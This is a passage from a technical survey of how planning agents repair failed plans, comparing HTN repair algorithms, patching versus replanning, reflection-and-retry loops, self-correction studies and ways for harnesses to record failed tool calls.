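- The copy of the last executed action also has the unexpected change among its effects.
- Every ordinary action now requires lₘ, so it has to wait until all the copies have run.
- Wherever a method contains an action that the agent has executed, the planner can use either the copy or the ordinary version.

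The planner works from the original initial state and builds a whole new tree. It may assign the executed actions to different methods than the ones that produced them, and it does not try to keep the rest of the old plan. Höller and colleagues note that finding a plan that begins with given actions is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case.

The transformation grew out of work on plan recognition, which infers an agent's task from its actions. *Hierarchical Plan Repair via Plan Recognition and Plan Correction* (Pantůčková and Barták, 2025) also builds on the connection between repair and plan recognition.

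### What each algorithm accepts as a repair

One test problem used by Zaidins and colleagues shows how much the definition matters. A satellite must photograph a target called phenomenon 6. It switches on its instrument, turns to a ground station, calibrates the instrument and turns back to the target. The instrument loses its calibration before the satellite takes the picture.

SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER treat the preparation as a failed task and repeat it, so the satellite calibrates the instrument a second time and then takes the picture. REWRITE has to report that no repair exists. Its plan must begin with the four actions already executed, including the first calibration, but the methods always follow a calibration with an observation, so they cannot produce a plan that calibrates twice in a row.

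The sales plan would have the same problem if region C's main archive went down after the subagent had opened it. SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER could switch to the second archive, but REWRITE could not, because no method opens one archive and then the other.

The better definition depends on what the methods are for. Höller and colleagues observe that a hierarchy can describe either "physics or advice". The toll payments are a rule that every plan must obey, so there is good reason to apply it to the repaired plan too. The satellite's methods describe a sensible routine for normal conditions, and calibrating twice does no harm. Both kinds of method look the same, so a repair algorithm can't distinguish them.

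REWRITE can also succeed where SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER fail. Suppose a traveller plans to buy a ticket and take the train. After the traveller buys the ticket, the railway cancels the train and the ticket office closes. Another method is to buy a ticket and take the bus, and the same ticket is valid on both. REWRITE can treat the earlier purchase as the first step of the bus method, since the office was open at the time. SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER would have to begin the bus method now, which is impossible because the traveller can no longer buy a ticket.

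Zaidins and colleagues prove how the three algorithms' possible repairs overlap. IPYHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFIXER can, because a plan that passes the strict check always passes the lenient one. It can also produce repairs that SHOPFIXER cannot, as the withdrawn signature shows. REWRITE can solve some problems that neither of the others can, and each of them can solve some that REWRITE cannot. SHOPFIXER can produce any repair that both REWRITE and IPYHOPPER can, because REWRITE builds complete trees in which the methods' preconditions hold.

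### How the algorithms perform

These proofs cover what each algorithm could find if it explored every option, but not how long that would take. To measure performance, Zaidins and colleagues used three sets of problems adapted from the International Planning Competition. In Satellite, spacecraft photograph targets. In Rovers, vehicles collect samples and images on another planet and send the data to a lander. In Openstacks, a factory fills orders that each combine several products.

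The researchers ran each of 20 Satellite, 20 Rovers and 30 Openstacks problems 50 times, each time inserting one randomly chosen disturbance at a random point in the plan. Disturbances included a loss of power, a lost sample and a failed shipment. An algorithm had 300 seconds to return a valid repaired plan.

| Problems | Runs | SHOPFIXER | IPYHOPPER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 60% to 85%, depending on the problem |
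| Rovers | 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Openstacks | 1,500 | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

On some problems, the systems differed much more than their averages did. On Rovers problem 20, SHOPFIXER repaired every plan, REWRITE repaired 82% and IPYHOPPER only 36%. IPYHOPPER did better than SHOPFIXER on just one Rovers problem, where it repaired all the plans and SHOPFIXER repaired 94%. On its worst Openstacks problem, IPYHOPPER repaired 72% of plans, while the other two repaired them all.

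IPYHOPPER has been proved able to produce every repair SHOPFIXER can, but it failed 75 times on Rovers, mainly because it ran out of time. In 57 of those failures, including all 32 on problem 20, it reached the time limit without an answer. By contrast, REWRITE established in 91 of its 98 failures that no repair existed under its stricter definition.

Time doesn't explain all the results, though. On Rovers problem 3, IPYHOPPER reported that 18 of the 50 plans had no repair, yet SHOPFIXER failed on only 14, so it found a repair in at least four cases where IPYHOPPER reported none. This may be because the two programs had different knowledge. IPYHOPPER's version of Rovers used a simpler way of finding routes, to keep the planner from looping. A program can therefore report that no repair exists when different methods or a different search would find one.

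IPYHOPPER was generally the fastest on Satellite and on the smaller problems, even though it runs in Python and SHOPFIXER runs in compiled Lisp, which is usually much quicker. IPYHOPPER doesn't take time to build causal links, which save little on easy problems. On larger problems, SHOPFIXER's links were worth building because they narrowed the search. SHOPFIXER's running times were also more consistent. IPYHOPPER is a reasonable choice for small plans that rarely fail, while SHOPFIXER is the safer choice for large plans with many dependencies.

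REWRITE was usually the slowest, because it plans everything again, including the part the agent has already executed. This result is weak evidence against the approach because no working version of REWRITE was available. Zaidins and colleagues wrote their own, and they say nobody has tuned it for speed yet. Members of the team had also developed SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER.

The results also depend on how people wrote the problems. Many disturbances in Openstacks would have left no way to recover, so the researchers added an action that resets an order to "waiting". This also made the problems easier for REWRITE, which solved all of them. Bansod and colleagues similarly point out that a planner that replans from the middle of a task may fail or produce a poor plan unless people write its methods with unexpected states in mind.

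### When the methods are wrong

All three algorithms assume that the methods and action descriptions are correct. They repair plans that events have disrupted but don't correct mistakes in the knowledge used to build those plans. If the only method for compiling the sales adds the figures before converting them, every plan it produces will have that flaw, and neither repair nor replanning will remove it.

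A mistake in the description of an action is easier to notice, because the agent observes something that the planner did not predict. But the algorithms treat the difference as a one-off event. REWRITE, for instance, adds the unexpected effects only to its copy of the last executed action and leaves the ordinary version unchanged. If that version wrongly lists conversion to euros as an effect of copying the figure, the prediction will fail for regions A, B and C in turn.

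Correcting the methods themselves is a separate problem. Lin and Bercher proved in 2021 that it is NP-complete even when the only permitted correction is to insert missing actions. This means that no known algorithm can solve every case quickly. *Modeling Assistance for Hierarchical Planning* (Lin, Höller and Bercher, 2024) introduced the first practical technique for HTNs. The program takes a faulty set of methods and a plan that is known to be correct but that the methods cannot produce, and looks for the fewest actions to insert into the methods so that they can produce the plan.

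Suppose the method for compiling sales has no conversion step, and the finance team supplies a correct plan that collects the figures, converts them, adds them up and writes the table. The program would find that inserting "convert" before "add" is enough to repair the method.

Like REWRITE, the program creates a new planning problem. In this problem, the planner may insert any action from the correct plan before, between or after the subtasks of each method. An insertion must apply every time the plan uses that method but adds to the cost only once, so the lowest-cost solution gives the smallest correction.

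Lin and colleagues tested the program on planning problems from the 2020 International Planning Competition. They deleted each action in each method with 30% probability, which left 167 problems with faulty methods. Given 20 minutes per problem, the program corrected 62 of the 167, or 37%.

A language model did much better on the same material. In *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, Lutalo and Bercher (2026) use the resemblance between methods and grammar rules, with actions as the words. Their program first removes the rules that cannot contribute to the correct plan. It then replaces all names with meaningless labels, so that the model cannot rely on having seen the problem before, and asks the model which actions to insert. Finally, a conventional parser checks whether the corrected rules can produce the plan.

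Lutalo and Bercher left out 11 of the 167 problems because the methods in those problems could already produce the given plan. On the remaining 156, OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, found a working correction for 145. The technique of Lin and colleagues solved 57, and a faster version that does not require the smallest correction solved 76. In the 57 cases where the size of the smallest correction was known, o4-mini matched it in 42. It failed more often on plans longer than about 40 steps. The comparison is not quite even, because a large language model needs far more computing hardware than the other programs. However, the parser checked the model's corrections and caught its mistakes.

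These techniques can insert missing actions, but they cannot delete or reorder existing ones. They therefore could not correct the method that adds up the sales before converting them, because inserting a conversion step before the addition would leave the original one in place after it. They also leave the descriptions of actions unchanged.

A successful correction may not be the one the methods' designer would have wanted. Several insertions can make the same plan possible, and the smallest is not always the right one. Lin and colleagues suggest that a person review the corrections, keep the good ones and let the program search again for the rest.

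The techniques also require a plan that is known to work, whereas an agent in the middle of a failing task usually has only a report that one plan failed. Lutalo and Bercher propose using invalid plans as further guidance in future work, and execution reports could supply them. They also describe LASP, an earlier system in which a language model analyses errors during execution, infers what information the planner lacked and updates its model of the world. They class LASP as work on non-hierarchical models and say that attempts to correct hierarchical ones had relied on systematic search.

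## Choosing between a local patch and a new plan

An agent that has found the fault in its plan must then decide how much to change. It can patch the failed part, extend the patch to more of the plan, or make a new plan from the current state.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning*, Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues give an example in which the patch has to cover more of the plan. A traveller plans to take a bus to the station and then a train to another city, but finds the station closed. No change within the rail journey will help, because every version of it needs the station. The planner therefore moves up to the task of getting to the other city and switches from rail to air. The traveller takes a bus to the airport, and any steps planned for after the journey can stay.

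### Measuring how much a plan changes

The simplest measure of plan stability counts steps. Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, use a formula that they take from Fox and colleagues. If π is the old plan and π′ the new one, the distance between them is

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

The first term is the number of steps removed and the second is the number added. Each occurrence of a repeated step counts separately. A smaller distance means the new plan is more stable.

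The sales plan has twelve steps, three for each region and three to finish the table. Suppose region C's main archive goes down before any subagent has started. The orchestrator can switch region C to the second archive, or it can ask the auditors for one file covering all three regions. Using the auditors' file takes three new steps: requesting it, opening it and copying the figures.

| New plan | Steps removed | Steps added | Distance | Steps in the new plan |
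|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second archive for region C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| One file from the auditors | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

Switching archives is the more stable repair, although the other plan is half as long. Saetti and Scala's example shows the same conflict between stability and length. An agent crossing a grid to reach a key finds a wall in its way after one move. The shortest new route takes six moves and has a distance of 11 from the old plan. The most stable route has a distance of 7 but takes eight moves, because the agent goes back to its starting square and around the wall to rejoin its old path.

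Counting steps also ignores their order. If the sales plan adds the figures before converting them, swapping those two steps turns a useless plan into a correct one, yet the distance between the two plans is zero. Goldman and colleagues add that the formula counts sending a different truck along the same road as at least as large a change as sending a boat. In their SHOPFIXER experiments, they instead used a compression program and treated two plans as similar if it could store both together in little more space than one alone.

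### The case for patching

Fox and colleagues (2006) used a planner called LPG to compare repair with replanning. Repair kept more of the old plan and could also be faster. Their tests changed only the starting situation, before the agent had carried out any actions.

In 2020, Goldman and colleagues extended the comparison to disturbances in the middle of a plan. They used over 700 problems from the Openstacks, Rovers and Satellite domains, and each disturbance broke some later part of the plan. SHOPFIXER repaired these plans faster than the underlying planner, SHOP3, made new ones, and the repaired plans were closer to the originals than the new plans were.

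Repair was again more stable when the same problems were run on an extended version of LPG, but it was clearly faster only on Openstacks. On most of the Rovers problems, LPG took about 0.02 seconds whether it repaired the plan or replaced it, so there was hardly any time to save. Patching a plan to save time therefore makes sense only when planning is slow.

Stability may matter more to the people who use the plan. Goldman and colleagues argue that radical changes over a trivial problem confuse users. Saetti and Scala argue that if people have already validated a plan, a stable repair leaves them less to validate again. A finance team that had approved the twelve-step plan would need to check only three new steps after the switch to the second archive. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiments measured planners, not people's reactions.

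### Why reusing a plan can be harder

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, found that in the worst case, reusing a plan is not provably more efficient than generating a new one. If the old plan contains nothing useful, repairing it amounts to planning from scratch, so a method that could repair every plan quickly could also solve every planning problem quickly.

Reusing a plan can be harder than planning from scratch if the planner has to be "conservative", which means keeping as much of the old plan as possible. The planner has to find a plan that works and also show that no other working plan keeps more of the old one.

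These worst-case results are compatible with the experiments because they cover every possible pairing of an old plan with a new problem, including hopeless ones. The experiments took working plans and broke them in one place, which usually left a good repair nearby. SHOPFIXER also accepts a repair that works without checking whether another would keep more of the old plan, so it is not conservative in this strict sense.

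Saetti and Scala require the new plan to be as close as possible to the old one. Their method creates a new planning problem in which repeating an old step costs 0 and each added or abandoned step costs 1, so the lowest-cost solution is the most stable plan. Even with this requirement, their method was more effective than replanning from scratch in many of their tests. However, it replaces the actions' original costs, so the planner can choose a plan that is long or has a high original cost if it reuses old steps.

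In the worst case, when a plan is badly formed and little of it is worth keeping, an agent can spend longer trying to repair it than it would take to write a new one.

### Travel plans with several cancellations

In the travel study by Yuan and colleagues, HTN repair and the best replanner were almost tied when an itinerary lost one booking. The researchers also tested a third approach, in which a language model edits the itinerary directly. They then tested all three approaches on 200 trips that had each lost two or all three of a flight, a hotel and an attraction at once. A valid itinerary still existed for every trip.

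The table gives ranges for replanning and direct editing because each was run with three language models. The last two columns cover only successful repairs.

| Approach | Trips fixed | Fixed when all three were lost | Average changes | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 84% to 93% | 40 to 46 of 50 | 9 | 57% |
| HTN repair | 89% | 41 of 50 | 2.2 | 87% |
| Direct editing | 67% to 76% | 19 to 32 of 50 | 2.1 to 2.2 | 86% to 87% |

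With its best model, replanning fixed eight more trips than HTN repair but made about four times as many changes. HTN repair failed on 22 trips, timing out after 300 seconds on 12 of them, though its median time was 2.3 seconds. An agent could probably get most of the benefit of both approaches by trying a repair for a few seconds and replanning if that fails.

Direct editing made small changes but used 35,000 to 68,000 tokens per trip, compared with 1,100 to 1,600 for replanning. The replanner's language model only had to extract the traveller's requirements, and a conventional constraint solver then built the itinerary.

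Yuan and colleagues caution that the approaches differed in their feedback, time limits and available options, as well as in how much they changed. Every itinerary was valid until something was cancelled, so the study cannot show which approach is best for a plan that was wrong from the start.

### Patching plans that were wrong from the start

*PLAN-AND-PATCH* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on plans that language models had written badly or that an executor had failed to carry out. The plans were for ALFWorld's household tasks and TextCraft, a game of crafting objects from ingredients. After a failure, the system blanks out the suspect steps, and a model fills the gap while the steps on either side stay fixed.

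The researchers trained two small models for this. One generates text from left to right, as most language models do. The other is a diffusion model, which can fill in many words at once and use the text on both sides of a gap.

Successful repair depended heavily on blanking out the right steps. When a judge with access to a correct plan chose the steps, the diffusion model repaired about 29% of 175 failed plans and the left-to-right model about 30%. When the executor chose them from its record of the run, as it would have to in practice, the rates fell to 17% and 21%. A patch in the wrong place leaves the fault in place and may replace a correct step.

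Each model had one attempt, and the repaired plan then ran from the beginning. A repair in the middle of a task could be harder, because the agent may have used up ingredients or moved things. The main experiments compare two models that both patch the plan, so they do not show whether a completely new plan would have done better.

In a separate test on travel and scheduling, the diffusion model succeeded on 53.7% of repairs and the left-to-right model on 27.0%. Each repair meant filling a gap that the researchers had cut into a correct plan. This differs from repairing a failed plan because the model can rely on everything around the gap.

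### Widening the response in stages

An agent doesn't have to settle on the size of the change in advance. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, built a system for simulated household robots that responds to a failed subgoal in stages:

1. It asks whether the subgoal matters to the task, and skips it if not. A robot that fails to clean a mug that is already clean can move on.
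2. If the subgoal matters, the system looks for missing preparation, such as picking up a knife before slicing, and adds those steps.
3. If it finds none, it looks for a workaround to replace the subgoal.
4. If the robot finishes the plan and the task is still incomplete, the system reviews the whole task for anything missing.

With GPT-4o making these decisions, the robot completed 36.5% of tasks, up from 24.9% with the same initial plans and no recovery. Removing either the preparation stage, which makes the narrowest patch, or the final review, which has the widest scope, lowered the success rate to 32.0%. Removing both lowered it to 26.0%, barely above the rate with no recovery, so these two stages provided most of the benefit. Only 1% of subgoals reached the workaround stage, and removing that stage lowered the success rate by about one percentage point, which could be chance.

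Workarounds are difficult partly because a substitute has to serve the same purpose. About half of the subgoals that reached this stage had failed because the robot could not find an object, so the model proposed a different object. In one case it suggested apples instead of lettuce for a salad. The benchmark did not accept such substitutions, and a person who asked for lettuce might not accept apples either.

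In the final review, the model could use what the robot had seen to fill gaps in a badly formed plan. Among tasks that succeeded only after the review, 63% needed steps or objects that the original plan had left out. In the other 37%, the robot repeated steps that had not had their intended effect. However, the review took place only when the task really was incomplete, and an agent outside a simulator would have to discover that for itself.

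### Replanning on a schedule

A planner can also make a new plan at regular intervals, without waiting for a failure. Wang, Karnik and colleagues tested this in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025), on four simulated tasks in which a robot arm sorts objects while obeying rules about which to move first. They ran each task with GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, using 50 starting arrangements for each of the 12 combinations of task and model. Nothing moved unless the robot moved it, so replanning could help only by correcting mistakes.

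Replanning after every two actions gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the advantage was statistically significant in only two. Replanning this often may have a small benefit that 50 trials were too few to confirm. Wang and colleagues point out that each new plan can correct a mistake but can also introduce one.

They also compared a planner that never replanned with one that replanned essentially only when an action failed. The second planner put objects in the right places more often in all 12 combinations, but it was no better at obeying the rules about order. A badly placed object can cause a collision and trigger a new plan, whereas moving objects in the wrong order may cause no error. The planner could also replan only once, which limited what it could correct.

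In another test, the researchers varied whether the model was given its previous plan, together with a record of which actions had succeeded. Including this information improved the completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28% on average. Models given the old plan introduced fewer new ordering mistakes, but in 16 of the 24 comparisons they corrected a smaller share of the existing ones. Only six of those 16 differences were statistically significant. The models tested were small or older, and stronger ones may stick less closely to a plan they are given.

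### How much to change

A patch makes sense when a failure affects only one branch, such as when only region C's archive is down. But if the subagents for A and B also report that their main archives no longer exist, the orchestrator should stop patching branches one at a time and question their shared method of using each region's main archive.

Every patch also relies on the levels of the plan above it, so those levels need to be sound. A useful check is whether the plan would have achieved the goal if the failed step had worked. If the archive is down and the plan also adds the figures before converting them, switching to the second archive removes the error message and keeps nine of the twelve steps, but the total is still meaningless.

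A fault near the top of the plan does not always require a new one. If two steps are in the wrong order, for example, the orchestrator can correct the order and keep any figures already collected. A new plan makes more sense when the whole approach is wrong, or when successive patches fail and each exposes another problem.

The consequences of changing commitments can outweigh both considerations. Yuan and colleagues' measure counts replacing a flight and replacing a museum visit as one change each, although the flight may be expensive to cancel and the visit free. An agent should give more weight to changes that cost money, create work for other people or undo something a person has approved. Asking the auditors for a single file makes the sales plan shorter, but it gives the auditors a new job and could mean missing the Friday deadline. The agent should keep the figures for A and B if they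 are still useful, but it should not keep a plan that cannot work just because collecting them took time.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that when the orchestrator replans, it should usually show the planner the old plan, because the old plan and its record of failures help the planner avoid new mistakes. When the top of the plan may be at fault, the orchestrator could also request a second version from a planner that hasn't been shown the first, and compare the two.

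## Reflecting on a failure and trying again

Whether an agent patches its plan or makes a new one, it has to use what the failed attempt revealed. An agent built on a language model usually does this in prose, through a reflection-and-retry loop:

1. The agent attempts a task, or one step of it.
2. It receives a verdict from a tool, a test, a person or a model.
3. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead.
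4. The agent tries again with the note in its context, meaning the text the model reads before it writes anything new.

The loop repeats until an attempt succeeds or the agent runs out of attempts.

Suppose the subagent for region B requests accounts up to "31/12/2025" from the archive and gets the error "invalid date". It notes that the archive may require the year first, then tries again with "2025-12-31". The loop suits this kind of mistake because the error comes from the archive itself and the next request immediately tests the guess.

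### From ReAct to Reflexion

Most of these loops build on ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. A ReAct agent alternates between written reasoning and actions. The program around the model, often called the harness, carries out each action and adds the action and its result to a transcript. The model can therefore use its next step to respond to an error, but it keeps nothing once the transcript is gone.

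In Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), a model that fails a task writes a critique, stores it and reads it before trying again. Reflexion doesn't retrain the model, so everything the model learns is in these notes. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 on its own. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it, without an outside verdict on whether the answer is right.

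Reflexion had more chances than GPT-4 alone to get each program right, so the comparison doesn't show how much the notes contributed. In later experiments, the loop's value depended heavily on where the verdict came from.

### When a model judges its own work

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models often failed to improve their reasoning, and sometimes made it worse, when they had only their own judgement. Earlier gains from self-correction had often depended on access to the correct answers, which an agent doesn't have while carrying out a task.

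In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 newer models with publicly available weights answer questions, then reconsider their answers without new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). The procedure varied between tests, so these counts are a rough guide to how often revision does harm.

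A second look can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let A be the share of answers that were right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − A) × R − A × H

Strong models have more right answers to lose, because A is high. Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right at first. When it reconsidered, it corrected 27 of the other 99 answers (27%) but spoiled 31 right ones (less than 3%), so it ended with four fewer right answers. A length limit had cut short about half of its initial reasoning, so it might behave differently with a higher limit.

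On the same test, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because only 17% of its first answers were right and it corrected 35% of the wrong ones. By the formula, revision at those rates would lower accuracy once more than about 65% of first answers were right.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. An orchestrator that routinely asks its subagents whether they are sure could therefore lose correct results.

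One possible remedy is a program that predicts which answers are worth revising, using signals such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, another model's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the selective program. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

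Models do better when they can check an answer for themselves. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true, which can be hard to do but is easy to check. A second pass raised Haiku's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini's from 97% to 100%. On this task, no model turned a right answer into a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases, but the rate reached 13.25% on two sets of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions.

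Models can also revise too readily. In Codenames, a word game with many reasonable moves, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower than it did without revision.

Plans contain both kinds of question. A model can reread a draft sales plan to check whether it converts the currencies before adding them, but it can't find out that way whether region C's accounts are audited. The strongest models of late 2026 may judge their own work better than the models in these tests, but they would still need to look at the accounts.

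### What outside feedback adds

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how much outside feedback helps models improve responses that the researchers had deliberately damaged. A large model fixed the problem in 86.3% of cases without feedback and 95.6% with it, while a small model's success rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9%.

Even good feedback doesn't always lead to a correction. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models resist using it. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and its familiarity with the data, but did not find the cause. Their attempts to fix the problem brought only modest improvements.

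An agent's decision to submit its work does not show that the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes trials in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the problems, according to an external check.

### Rule-based and model-written notes

A harness can write the note itself, using simple rules. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (Zhang, Chen and Feng, 2026) compared such notes with notes written by a model. The paper's system lists the datasets used in research papers, and each version processed up to 50 papers with the same 7-billion-parameter model.

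| Version | Dataset records found |
|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps, no reflection | 158 |
| Rule-based reflection, with memory and retries | 165 |
| The same, plus model-written reflection | 168 |

The rules scored each result and flagged problems such as an empty list. Model-written notes added only three records. Differences this small could be due to chance, because the researchers ran each version once. They also had no answer key, so some of the extra records may be wrong.

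In one run, on a paper about the mathematics of decision-making, the rules treated an empty list of datasets as a failure, so the agent kept searching until it reached its retry limit. It found nothing, possibly because the paper used no datasets. A rule that can't distinguish an item the agent overlooked from one that doesn't exist will cause pointless retries.

In another run, the model wrote a note saying that it had relied on the beginning of a paper and recommending a look at the sections on experiments. The advice was sensible, but the agent could not act on it because it had no tool for fetching a particular section.

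### Training models to write better notes

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) trained small models to reflect. When a model failed a task, it wrote a note about what went wrong and tried again. If the second attempt succeeded, the training rewarded the words of the note but not those of the answer. The aim was to teach reflection in general rather than solutions to particular problems.

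One task was to choose a software function and fill in its inputs. Before training, Qwen2-7B got 66.4% right on the first try and 69.4% after a note and a retry. After training, it got 72.2% and 77.3%. With the retry, it slightly outperformed an untrained model ten times its size, which also had a retry and got 76.6%.

After training, the models' average gain from a retry rose from 3.5 to 4.7 percentage points on function calls and from 4.8 to 8.6 on arithmetic puzzles. First attempts, which come before the models write any note, improved more, by about 8 points on function calls and 12 on puzzles. The training therefore seems to have made the models better at the tasks as well as at reflecting. No group of models retried without a note, so the experiment can't show how much the notes themselves contributed.

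In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model identified the turn where a run first went wrong and restarted from there, keeping the earlier steps. It then trained on the corrected run with the note removed, so that it would learn to act correctly without one. Taking out the reflect-and-retry stage lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success from 92.8% to 89.4% on ALFWorld's household tasks and from 72.1% to 56.2% on GSM8K, but it also disabled another part of the training that relied on that stage.

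Many retries still failed to help. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the retry beat the original attempt 74% of the time on ALFWorld, but only 37% of the time on a shopping task and 20% on simulated science experiments. Shi and colleagues also reran the method from *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, which outperformed GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in only 16 of 27 comparisons.

### Why a correct error message can fail to help

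Language models tend to repeat text already in their context. This causes trouble for ReAct-style agents, because the harness records each failed action next to its error message. The error message gives the model a reason to avoid the action, but having the action in context makes it easier to copy.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which influence is stronger. The measure, called corrective gain, is the log-probability of the failed action before the harness records the failure, minus its log-probability afterwards:

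G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, e)

Here C is the context before the attempt, a is the failed action and e is the error message. P(a | C) is the probability that the model will write a after reading C. A positive gain means that recording the failure made the model less likely to repeat the action, as intended. If the probability rises from 1% to 5%, the gain is log 0.01 − log 0.05, or about −1.6 with natural logarithms.

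Gumaan tested six models, ranging from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office where they used tools to manage files, contacts and calendars. The failed tool calls were altered versions of correct ones, with errors such as a missing input or a misspelt tool name, so every model faced the same mistakes.

The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4, or about −1 per token (a word or piece of a word). When the comparison covered only four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed action rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

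Exact repeats were less common. When models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the whole failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The 19% is an average across models, which ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two of the others.

To separate the two influences, Gumaan also tested a neutral reply, n, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The change in log-probability then has two parts:

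- The part due to the action's text being in the context is log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C).
- The part due to marking the action as failed is log P(a | C, a, e) − log P(a | C, a, n).

The two parts add up to −G. For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, they were 11.7 and 2.2, so the corrective gain G was −13.9. Across all six models, the text itself accounted for 83% of the effect.

In the office test, marking a call as failed made the models slightly more likely to repeat it, when it should have made them less likely to. This is possibly because the error message named the tool and its inputs again. In a second test, where three of the models repaired short Python programs, marking a program as failed slightly reduced the chance of a repeat. The models were therefore using some information from the error messages, but their tendency to copy outweighed it.

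Clearer error messages made little difference to how often models repeated a failed call. Adding a hint about the correct input had no measurable effect on the two models Gumaan used for this test. Quoting the failed call in the error message made a repeat more likely, as did recording the same failure twice.

Gumaan did not test any large models, and most current agents use models far bigger than 1.7 billion parameters. Within the SmolLM2 family, the gain was −23.9 in the smallest model and −13.9 in the largest, so the problem may be mild or absent in large models. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero gain at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion.

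### Four ways to record a failure

Gumaan then ran one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 office tasks with several kinds of harness. The model always chose the most likely next token and had up to six steps per task.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the failed call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
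| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept both, but banned the exact call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the attempt made the model repeat its mistake most often, because deletion restored the context that had produced the mistake. A model that samples its words with some randomness might write something different.

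The ban stopped most repeats but didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one run with the standard harness, the model tried to save a file with the same invalid call five times. With the ban in place, it kept the invalid part and added pieces of the error message as an extra input, and that call failed too.

A description might read "attempt 1 failed: an argument was badly formatted". In the six-model test, descriptions removed 76% of the unwanted effect. They also halved exact repeats in the 24 tasks, although that difference could be due to chance. But they hide the failed call, which a model may need to see to work out its mistake.

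The instruction had no clear effect on repetition, yet the model solved 14 tasks with it and 10 without. Gumaan does not explain the difference. Because the experiment used only one very small model and 24 tasks, it is better evidence about repetition than about which harness solves the most tasks. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose when it needed to call a tool, which no way of recording failures would fix.

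### Retrying in a contaminated context

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) recommends deleting the failed attempt, arguing that it contaminates the context and makes later mistakes more likely.

In Yang's model, a task has T steps that must all succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability, ε₁, once the context holds a failed attempt. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ, and each later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. The chance of succeeding within K attempts is

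p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

Yang applies this to a coding agent from the company Verdent that solved 76.1% of problems in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%, but Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2%, so the match is not evidence for the theory.

A simpler explanation is that some problems are harder than others, so an agent that has failed a problem once is likely to fail it again, whatever is in its context. Yang also cites two agents that started afresh on each attempt, and they fell even further short of the solve rate predicted for independent attempts. One of them, USEagent, solved 33.2% of problems in one attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas five independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to differences in difficulty,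 which could also explain Verdent's results.

In the model, Yang thus assumes that a clean context helps, and nobody has measured that benefit in this data. The assumption is plausible for an agent whose context has filled up with wrong guesses, but Gumaan's experiment shows that an agent with no record of a failure can repeat it. A sensible compromise is to start with a fresh context and carry over a short description of what failed.

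### Finding another way

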